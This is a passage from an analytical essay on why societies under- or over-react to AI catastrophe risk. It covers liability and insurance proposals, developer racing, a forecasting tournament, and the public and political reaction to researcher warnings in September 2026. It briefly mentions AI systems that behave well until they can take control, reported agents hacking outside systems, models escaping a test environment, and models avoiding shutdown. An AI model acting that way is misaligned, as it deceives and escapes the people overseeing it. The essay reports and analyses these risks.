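The insurer's liability is also limited, so with $2 billion of cover, it loses no more from a $100 trillion catastrophe than from a $2 billion one. Trout accepts that nobody can sell insurance against extinction, but expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two are related. This is plausible for measures that stop criminals from stealing a model, but less plausible if the danger is an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control, because there might be no smaller accidents for an insurer to prevent.

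The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, since insurers have struggled to do this for cybersecurity. Trout replies that insurers could still set rough prices based on the size of a company's operations. This would make rapid expansion more expensive, though it would not reward good safety work.

Insurers can also overlook a danger completely. Before September 11, 2001, they typically included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that insurers are especially likely to overlook dangers from AI because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. It proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe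 scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. A federal programme already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism, and once had them estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive bomb in Atlanta.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a detailed story can make an event seem more likely than it is. Carpenter and colleagues would therefore keep the writers and underwriters independent of each other, and they expect the exercise to reduce excessive fears as well as complacency. But underwriters would still have no record of AI catastrophes to check their estimates against.

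### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller, related accident occurs. As Trout and colleagues describe his proposal, a company that narrowly avoided a catastrophe would pay extra (punitive) damages to reflect the loss it had risked.

Suppose an AI system has a 20 percent chance each year of causing an accident that costs $100 million. The same flaw also has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe, which adds $1 billion to society's expected annual loss. If the smaller accident happens, a court could add $5 billion in punitive damages, which is $1 billion divided by 20 percent. The company's expected liability is then 20 percent of $5.1 billion, or $1.02 billion a year, the same as society's expected loss from both dangers. The company would pay after the smaller accident, while it still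 had money and courts still existed.

The proposal stops working when the risk of catastrophe is too high. If the chance were 1 percent a year, the court would have to add $5 trillion, and a company worth $1 trillion could not pay that either. The proposal also requires a smaller accident to happen first and a court to estimate how close that accident came to a catastrophe. American courts might also reject such large awards. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm, and in this example they are 50 times as large.

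Large penalties could also encourage companies to hide near misses. Trout and colleagues report that lawyers sometimes bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Some scholars would limit or ban punitive damages to make AI companies easier to insure. Weil's proposal could therefore make it harder to get the insurance that Trout wants to require.

### Harms too widely spread for a lawsuit

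A developer may also escape liability for harm it could easily afford to pay for. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) argues that developers have too little incentive to prevent harms spread across society, such as AI systems that gradually distort people's values or weaken political institutions. If a chatbot did $10 of harm to each of 300 million people, the total would be $3 billion, but hardly anyone would sue over $10. Even if they sued together, they would have to prove that this chatbot had caused the harm. Kolt thinks markets are unlikely to deal with such dangers, so he wants regulators to anticipate them.

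Many benefits of AI are also widely spread, however, and developers do not receive their full value either. The argument shows that developers' incentives differ from society's, but judging whether developers are doing too much would require comparing the harms with the benefits. It also applies to common harms, so it does not specifically explain the neglect of rare catastrophes. It is most relevant to rare catastrophes if many small harms could add up to one, for instance by slowly weakening a country's institutions until they failed in a crisis.

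### Racing as a commons problem

Even a developer that could pay for any accident might take too many risks because of competition. A company that releases a powerful model first gains customers and investors, while everyone shares the danger. Hardin's herders face the same choice when they decide whether to add another cow to the pasture. If one company slows down, it loses business to its rivals, and the danger from their models remains.

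Trout thinks this race leads companies to neglect safety research on catastrophes in particular. Companies have good reason to fix frequent errors because customers notice them. But research on rare disasters gives a company little advantage over competitors, who can often use the results without paying for them. He cites reports of leading companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities or finishing them only after release. Critics of a slowdown could reply that competition also benefits the public by bringing useful products sooner.

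Having more developers can increase the risk of disaster even if all of them have good intentions. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a disastrous system is safe to release. If ten developers decide independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent.

The danger is also an uncommons problem. AI developers may get no warning comparable to the thinning grass that herders can see, and competition law can make it risky for them to agree to slow down.

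Developers would die in a human extinction too, which gives them a real reason for restraint that, unlike a fine, does not depend on how much money they have. But developers who consider only themselves and their families leave out almost everyone else who would die. Suppose an executive could make $100 million by moving faster, which would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction. At $7 million per life, the expected cost is $56 trillion for everyone alive, but only $70,000 for the executive and nine loved ones. Even an executive who valued those ten lives a thousand times more highly would put the cost at $70 million, and would still gain by moving faster.

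Few people would accept a 10 percent chance of their family dying for any amount of money, so self-preservation should matter more to developers who think the danger is high. They may still go ahead if they expect their rivals to build the same system. If stopping would reduce the risk only from 10 percent to 9 percent, they would give up their company and still face most of the danger. Fear of death also does little to restrain developers who think their own system is safe. Trout expects the company that moves fastest to be the one that most underestimates the risk.

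## A forecasting tournament and the case that low concern is a judgement

People may worry little about an AI catastrophe because they have considered the danger and judged it very unlikely, rather than because of neglect, bias or bad incentives. This is easiest to believe of people who have spent weeks on the question and have a record of predicting other events well. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, recruited such people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and had them argue with specialists who were more worried.

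### Four months of argument

Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. The rest were superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier research had been unusually accurate on questions such as the winner of a foreign election or the price of gold.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, and later in teams that mixed the two groups. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than 5 million words to explain them.

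Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash. The institute also set money aside to reward accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so for long-term questions it rewarded people for predicting what superforecasters and other experts would say. A separate test with 1,500 people gave some support for this method. Those who tried to match superforecasters' answers were about as accurate on short-term questions as those rewarded for being right, and both groups were more accurate than people with no reward. But the tournament's main figures are the participants' own beliefs, which the institute did not reward.

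| Median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The experts halved their estimate, which cut the gap from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. They still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, compared with twelve times at the start. Karger said news about AI safety during those months might explain the change just as well as persuasion could. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially moved the other. The tournament closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures show what participants thought at that time.

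Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The AI experts forecast that an advanced system would arrive in 2046, and the superforecasters forecast 2060. They disagreed more about what would follow. The superforecasters were more confident that researchers would learn to make AI act on human values, and that regulation or caution would keep people from using dangerous systems. They gave a 2 to 3 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, while the experts gave 25 percent.

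The institute then brought together 22 people with more extreme views. The worried group initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's opinion, came to understand each other's arguments, but they barely changed their estimates. They also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might change their minds. They expected even the best of these to narrow the 25-point gap by only about 1 point.

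The two groups agreed much more over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of an AI disaster within 1,000 years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. A disaster meant extinction or the loss of at least half of humanity along with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of their dispute was therefore about when the danger would arrive. Someone who expects it in several centuries can reasonably leave most precautions until later without neglecting the danger.

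### How the shorter forecasts turned out

Events have now settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of these were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
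| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. Across all 38 questions, however, the groups were about equally accurate. Both were far too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change.

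More recent forecasts show the same pattern for AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

These results weaken the sceptics' case only where it relied on slow progress. Most of the case did not, since the superforecasters already expected advanced AI within a few decades and thought people would manage it. The institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about long-term risk, so the results do not show which group was right about extinction.

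In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes one survey, which asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. The experts put the chance at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, according to *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If the yearly risk stayed the same after that, the total would reach about 6 percent by 2100. The tournament's AI experts had put the chance of a disaster that size at 12 percent, and its superforecasters had put it at 2 percent.

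The panel's experts knew how fast AI had advanced and still thought a catastrophe before 2030 very unlikely. This is good evidence that an informed person can have little concern about the next few years. Christiano's estimate of a 10 percent chance of a takeover within a year is also far from the typical expert's view, although a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers found an error after the panel's launch in how the institute had presented a question that involved predicting other people's answers, and the institute revised its report.

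### Why a good record may not carry over

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two. Most evidence about forecasting comes from questions where the true probability was between 20 and 80 percent. A forecaster who answers hundreds of these can learn from frequent corrections, which are unavailable for forecasts about extinction.

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to test. Suppose two forecasters each answer 100 unrelated questions about events that have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. One correctly says 1 in 1,000 every time, and the other says 1 in 1,000,000. There is a 90 percent chance (0.999^100) that none of the events happens, and in that case the second forecaster scores slightly better despite being wrong by a factor of 1,000.

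AI forecasting systems have the same limitation. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how their accuracy declines on other kinds. The institute has begun publishing AI-made forecasts of catastrophic risks. These forecasts are cheap and quick to update, but an AI system's record on ordinary questions is no better a guide to its accuracy on extinction than a superforecaster's record is.

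The experts' higher estimates have a different weakness, selection bias. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to study the danger for a living and to volunteer for a tournament about it. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the full report as saying that about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Another comment notes that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

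Selection may also have worked in the other direction. Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts did not join because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters told him they had declined because they did not think the risks were real and would rather do crosswords or read. Their absence would have made the superforecasters' median too high.

Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004 percent by 2100, so the experts were not pessimistic about every risk. The groups agreed on risks where scientists have a record of past events to work from, but not on those without one. Still, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. They might be pessimists by temperament, or have good reasons to think that civilisation is fragile whatever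 the threat.

Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing mistake. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. These results count against assuming that concern is unbiased and that only calm needs explaining. However, sceptics also face little risk of being proved wrong about the distant future, so their forecasts could be biased in the same way.

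### Reasons given on a podcast

If low concern is a judgement, the people who hold it should be able to give reasons. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several AI models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman interview podcast into premises. They sorted each premise into one of five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic.

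Speakers on opposite sides disagreed mainly about what would happen and what would cause it, and rarely about current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and have similar views of today's technology. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and defences to keep pace, such as a personal assistant that blocks manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control of AI would require enormously complex software to run without a single error for a century or more, and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

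A sceptic like LeCun has evidently considered the danger. But people can find reasons for a view they already hold, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about what first led the speakers to their opinions. Podcast guests also have unusually developed views, so LeCun's argument does not show that a legislator who has never heard it is exercising judgement.

### Acting when nobody can defend a number

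Some sceptics reject probabilities for AI catastrophe altogether. In *The problem with P(doom)* (short for "the probability of doom"), the economist and columnist Harford (2026) mocks the habit of making up a number when the considerations become too complicated to keep in mind.

This objection has a long history. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. John Maynard Keynes wrote "we simply do not know" about distant matters such as the price of copper in twenty years. Sunstein accepts that regulators sometimes face uncertainty of this kind. Carpenter and colleagues point out that for AI disasters nobody has thought of yet, there is not even a definite event to assign a probability to.

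Tokson (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments should act anyway. He was replying to the computer scientists who write *AI Snake Oil*. They hold that a state should not restrict freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and that no past event is a guide to extinction by AI. Tokson answers that governments already regulate climate change and pandemics without exact odds. He favours maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

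The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated the rule with a choice. The first option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds should take the second, because an extra $50 is not worth an unknown chance of being shot.

AI differs from this example because the possible gains are much larger than $50. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary benefits to health, safety and wealth. Applying the rule to every pandemic risk could keep people at home indefinitely. He also notes that the rule's supporters once used it against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that those examples now look badly out of date. Gardiner would limit the rule to realistic threats, but deciding which threats are realistic already requires a rough idea of their probability.

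Tokson thinks experts can estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction. They would multiply the chance that AI surpasses people, the chance that it then acts against human interests, and the chance that this leads to extinction. To estimate the last, they could consider how many species humans have wiped out. Chances of 80, 20 and 10 percent give 1.6 percent, while 90, 50 and 50 percent give 22.5 percent. The method makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but it doesn't help them decide which analogy to trust. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equivalent. Half of the tournament's AI experts gave 3 percent or less for extinction by 2100.

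Deciding whether to take a precaution may require knowing only that the risk is above some threshold. Suppose a precaution costs $20 billion a year and would reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $7 million, the precaution is worth buying when the yearly chance of extinction is above 1 in 280,000. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is high enough to justify it. A sceptic could reply that nobody knows whether the precaution would work, or that it might delay medicines that save more lives. But thinking extinction improbable is not by itself a reason to do nothing. When the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

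### Telling a judgement from a bias

A considered view should change with evidence but not much with the wording or vividness of a description, while a biased view may do the opposite. The institute's survey of the public is an example. Several hundred people recruited online first gave a median chance of 2 percent for human extinction from AI by 2100, between the superforecasters' answer and the experts'. When the institute showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events and asked again, their median fell to 1 in 30 million.

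The public's answer fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000, although people had learned nothing new about AI. The second version of the question also asked for odds instead of a percentage, which may have contributed. Some people seem to have meant only that the risk was tiny, because when the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, several chose the lowest one that remained. The $20 billion precaution would be a bargain if the risk were 2 percent but a waste of money if it were 1 in 30 million. It is therefore impossible to tell from these answers whether people have judged the risk to be low.

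As of 2024, the institute had not repeated this test on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected both groups to be less affected because they were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. If their estimates also fell by several orders of magnitude, the 3 percent and 0.38 percent figures would be much less informative than they appear.

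The sceptics in the smaller study said their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent if, by 2030, an independent evaluator found AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They gave this about a 1 percent chance. If it happens, others can check whether the sceptics revise their estimate as they said they would. Doing so would show judgement, whereas finding a new reason to stay at 0.1 percent would probably mean they were defending a conclusion.

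The institute's panel can also show this over time, because its members answer some questions more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that they have already been asked to update their 2025 forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040. An unchanged forecast would be ambiguous, since a person may keep the same answer out of stubbornness or because they were already well informed. A change after a real incident would also be hard to interpret, because the incident would be vivid as well as informative. Researchers could separate the effects of vividness and information by giving some people a dry summary of the incident and others a dramatic account with the same facts. If only the dramatic account raised concern, the increase would be due to the presentation rather than the facts.

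## The September 2026 warnings from AI researchers

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months. He wrote that the people building AI believe that "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. PBS reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Other researchers had already made much the same case in public, so the reaction is some evidence about whether concern depends on new information.

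According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was genuine but inadequate for the pressure it was under. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Hardin's herders were in the same position. Coxon also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to carry on.

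Researchers still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it act as people intend). Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", and that more senior employees were generally more worried. The computer scientist Newport quotes both posts at length in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* and finds them more shocking than the resignation.

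Earlier warnings had reached far fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon with Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million views in two days. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September (Forlini, 2026). Yet Hubinger's estimate was close to the 10 to 20 percent odds of an AI catastrophe that Geoffrey Hinton gave after he left Google in 2023.

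Members of Congress responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, called the risk "scary as hell". Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, asked for a special session on AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes dozens of members, most of them Democrats, calling for urgent action. Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch", a special committee on AI and a pause in development. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that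 developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

President Trump said on 10 September that he had no such concerns. The House was due to meet for only four more days before a six-week recess and the November elections.

### Polls on human survival

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, for a total of 63 percent who saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

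Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, reported the highest figure. In it, 38 percent of adults were very concerned that AI might one day threaten human survival and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned, for a total of 73 percent.

Some of that 73 percent may have been thinking of something other than a takeover. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Coxon's posts were mainly about the less common worry, systems that nobody could control.

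None of these figures shows a rise by itself. Showing one requires asking the same question at different times, as YouGov has done since 2023. In November 2023, it asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" (YouGov, 2023). Eighteen percent were very concerned and 25 percent somewhat concerned, a total of 43 percent. In 2025, YouGov reported that concern had risen since March of that year, well before Coxon's resignation.

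By September 2026, 61 percent of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42 percent in 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. If liberals are 30 percent of adults and nobody else changed their mind, the national figure would have risen by about 6 points in three years. It is unclear how much of the increase among liberals came after the warnings.

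Two other reports suggest that concern about AI rose in September. Reuters published *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) on 22 September, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) used a poll from 18 to 21 September. In that poll, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

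But Quinnipiac had also asked one of its questions in March, and the answers had barely changed by September, when 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 percent expected more good than harm. People may have become more worried about extinction without changing their view of AI in ordinary life, but six months of news about extinction and hacking had not made them noticeably more hostile to AI overall.

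The wording of these questions also makes the answers hard to interpret. In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter points out that YouGov's question is ambiguous, because people asked how concerned they are about the end of the human race could answer according to how likely they think it is or how bad it would be. Someone who thinks extinction would be terrible but has a one in a million chance could truthfully say they are concerned or that they are not. Agreeing with Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" commits a person to even less, since almost anything could potentially be a threat.

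### What was already high

Most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down long before September 2026. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported a Harris poll on the subject in May 2025. That October, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, released a survey that asked about an immediate pause. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) described a Fox News poll of registered voters in December, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026. The Politico and Quinnipiac polls came after the warnings, followed on 8 October by an AP-NORC poll in AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

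| Published | What people supported or believed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Companies should create AI slowly, even if that delays breakthroughs | 77% |
| October 2025 | Development of advanced AI should pause until it is proven safe | Just under two-thirds |
| December 2025 | A careful approach is better than rushing to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% |
| May 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 71% |
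| *Coxon resigns, 8 September 2026* | | |
| 16 September 2026 | AI is "good enough" and development should pause | 48% |
| 30 September 2026 | Companies should slow down, or stop until safety can be evaluated | 77% |
| 8 October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

The questions differ too much for the last three rows to show a decline, but there is no sign of a sharp rise. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47 percent wanted to slow down and 30 percent wanted to stop for the time being. The total, 77 percent, matches the Harris figure from 16 months earlier.

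Demand for regulation was also high. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, and 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. The Quinnipiac question describes a specific and fairly mild rule, which is easier to support than a general complaint about the government.

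### Unavailability without a disaster

Read strictly, Wiener's first cause implies that people worry little about a danger when they can't recall a past example. The 43 percent in YouGov's 2023 poll is already hard to reconcile with this, because nobody had seen anything like an AI catastrophe.

By September 2026 people did have real incidents to recall. AI agents had hacked outside systems over the summer, and two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment. These incidents were far less serious than extinction, but they may have made Coxon's warning easier to believe, as the Three Mile Island accident did for *The China Syndrome*. A looser version of the theory, in which small events can stand in for a large one, is therefore still plausible, but it can't explain the concern that people had expressed three years earlier.

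Another YouGov survey from 2023 complicates the idea that harmless experience with chatbots calms people. In it, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70 and 69 percent), so the frequent users were not simply more anxious people. They may have read more about AI, which could lead them both to use it and to worry about it. If frequent use calmed them, something else had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

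Recent experience is also a poor guide to which catastrophes people consider likely. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Of the three best-known dangers, 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic. Covid had killed millions of people within the previous six years, so a pandemic should have been easy to imagine. Perhaps fewer people chose it because they remembered that humanity had survived Covid.

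The polls also bear on Wiener's expectation that experts will worry more than the public about the rarest extreme risks. For AI, whether they do depends on which experts one asks. Half of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 percent or less. The public does not seem calmer than those experts, since 17 percent think AI is almost certain to be able to destroy humanity. Hubinger and Marks, however, sound more worried than most of the public.

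This test has two limits. People's numerical answers about extinction are unstable. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's median fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, so "almost certain" may express alarm more than a probability. Wiener's claim is also about very improbable events, and someone who accepts Hubinger's 10 percent does not think an AI catastrophe is one. The results are evidence against applying the claim to AI, at least with respect to worry, but they are little evidence about asteroids.

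### How a warning spreads

Lichtenberg asked why Coxon's warning spread when similar ones had not. He thought it was partly because people were already angry about data centres. Several pollsters found that opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 77 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. Hinton and Leike had spoken before the backlash began.

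This helps to explain why Hinton and Leike had less effect, but it doesn't explain why Congress responded less to an open letter in July 2026 than it did to Coxon. In the letter, more than 1,100 people who worked at leading AI companies urged the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, all far more senior than Coxon, and opinion had already turned against data centres by then.

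Chance may have made the difference. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how a belief can reinforce itself as it spreads, a process they called an availability cascade. As people repeat a description of a danger, it becomes easier to recall and so seems more likely, which leads more people to talk about it. The apparent agreement persuades some people, while others have private doubts but go along to avoid looking foolish or callous.

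Economists have a simple model of the first group. Suppose people decide one after another whether a danger is real. Each has a private hunch that is right 60 percent of the time and can see earlier people's decisions but not their hunches. The first person follows their own hunch. If the second person's hunch conflicts with the first person's decision, the evidence is evenly balanced and the second person tosses a coin.

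Once the first two people have made the same decision, the third person and everyone after should copy them, even against their own hunches. The chance that the first two are both right is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2), or 48 percent, and the chance that they are both wrong is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2), or 28 percent. In the other 24 percent of cases they disagree, and the next two people start again. The crowd therefore ends up right 48/(48 + 28), or 63 percent, of the time, so even a million people who agree are hardly more reliable than one person with a hunch, who is right 60 percent of the time.

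By this reasoning, 150 million views are almost no evidence of whether Coxon was right. As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. An early post may take off because of its timing or who shared it first.

Unlike the late arrivals in this model, Hubinger and Marks study the problem for a living and could draw on more than Coxon's post. But their views were not fully independent, because they work at the same company and probably read much of the same research. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

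The polls suggest that the cascade, if there was one, spread attention more than belief. A large majority already wanted AI to slow down, and when Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or good, the results were almost the same in September as in March. The most visible change was that politicians and journalists talked more about extinction.

### Whether the alarm was a panic

Trump was the bluntest critic. On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The senior Democrat on one House committee was also doubtful. Speaking anonymously to Solender, the Democrat said of Coxon "I think he's wrong" and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

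In a more detailed criticism, Newport explains that the systems in question are agents, which are ordinary computer programs built around a language model. The program sends the model a description of its goal and current situation, carries out whatever the model suggests, and repeats. Millions of software developers use such agents safely. Newport cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of records of its coding agents, which found no high-severity incident.

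He thinks the real danger comes from a small class of agents that have hacking tools and few safeguards and run for days without supervision. He argues that companies could stop developing these agents and lose almost none of their expected revenue, and that they continue because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. He doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own.

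This is a criticism of the researchers' forecast, but Newport is also worried about what the companies are doing. He calls for action and suggests that Congress step in. The OpenAI scan is also weak evidence about the agents he fears. If it covered 30 million records, finding no incidents would put the true rate below about 1 in 10 million with 95 percent confidence, but only for coding agents doing ordinary work.

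Other critics suspected the warnings were marketing, because calling a product dangerous enough to end the world implies that it is very powerful. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26 percent thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. The marketing theory fits Coxon poorly. He left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Goedecke adds in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that people in the field have been writing about this danger since the mid-2000s, long before companies were selling chatbots.

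Sincere people can still be mistaken, and the researchers were better placed to know some of the things they said than others. Hubinger was describing his own workplace when he said that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and few people are in a better position to know. His 10 percent estimate, however, is a forecast about an event nobody has seen. Insiders know more than most people about how the systems behave, but they have no record of correct predictions about extinction. People who fear AI are also more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

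How much a warning should change a listener's view depends on how surprising it is. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is serious, and that insiders would be twice as likely to give such a warning if it were. The odds rise from 5:95 to 10:95, a probability of 9.5 percent. But if the listener expected some researchers to resign in protest whether or not the danger was serious, the warning should hardly change their view. After Leike, Sharma and the July letter, one more resignation was not very surprising, though it was more surprising when a senior researcher who stayed at the company said publicly that it had no plan.

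Forlini instead complained that Coxon left people anxious without telling them what to do. A warning without a remedy may well produce worry that fades. Coxon did object to private companies deciding alone, which implies a role for government, but that also gives a frightened reader little to act on.

### A worry that few voters put first

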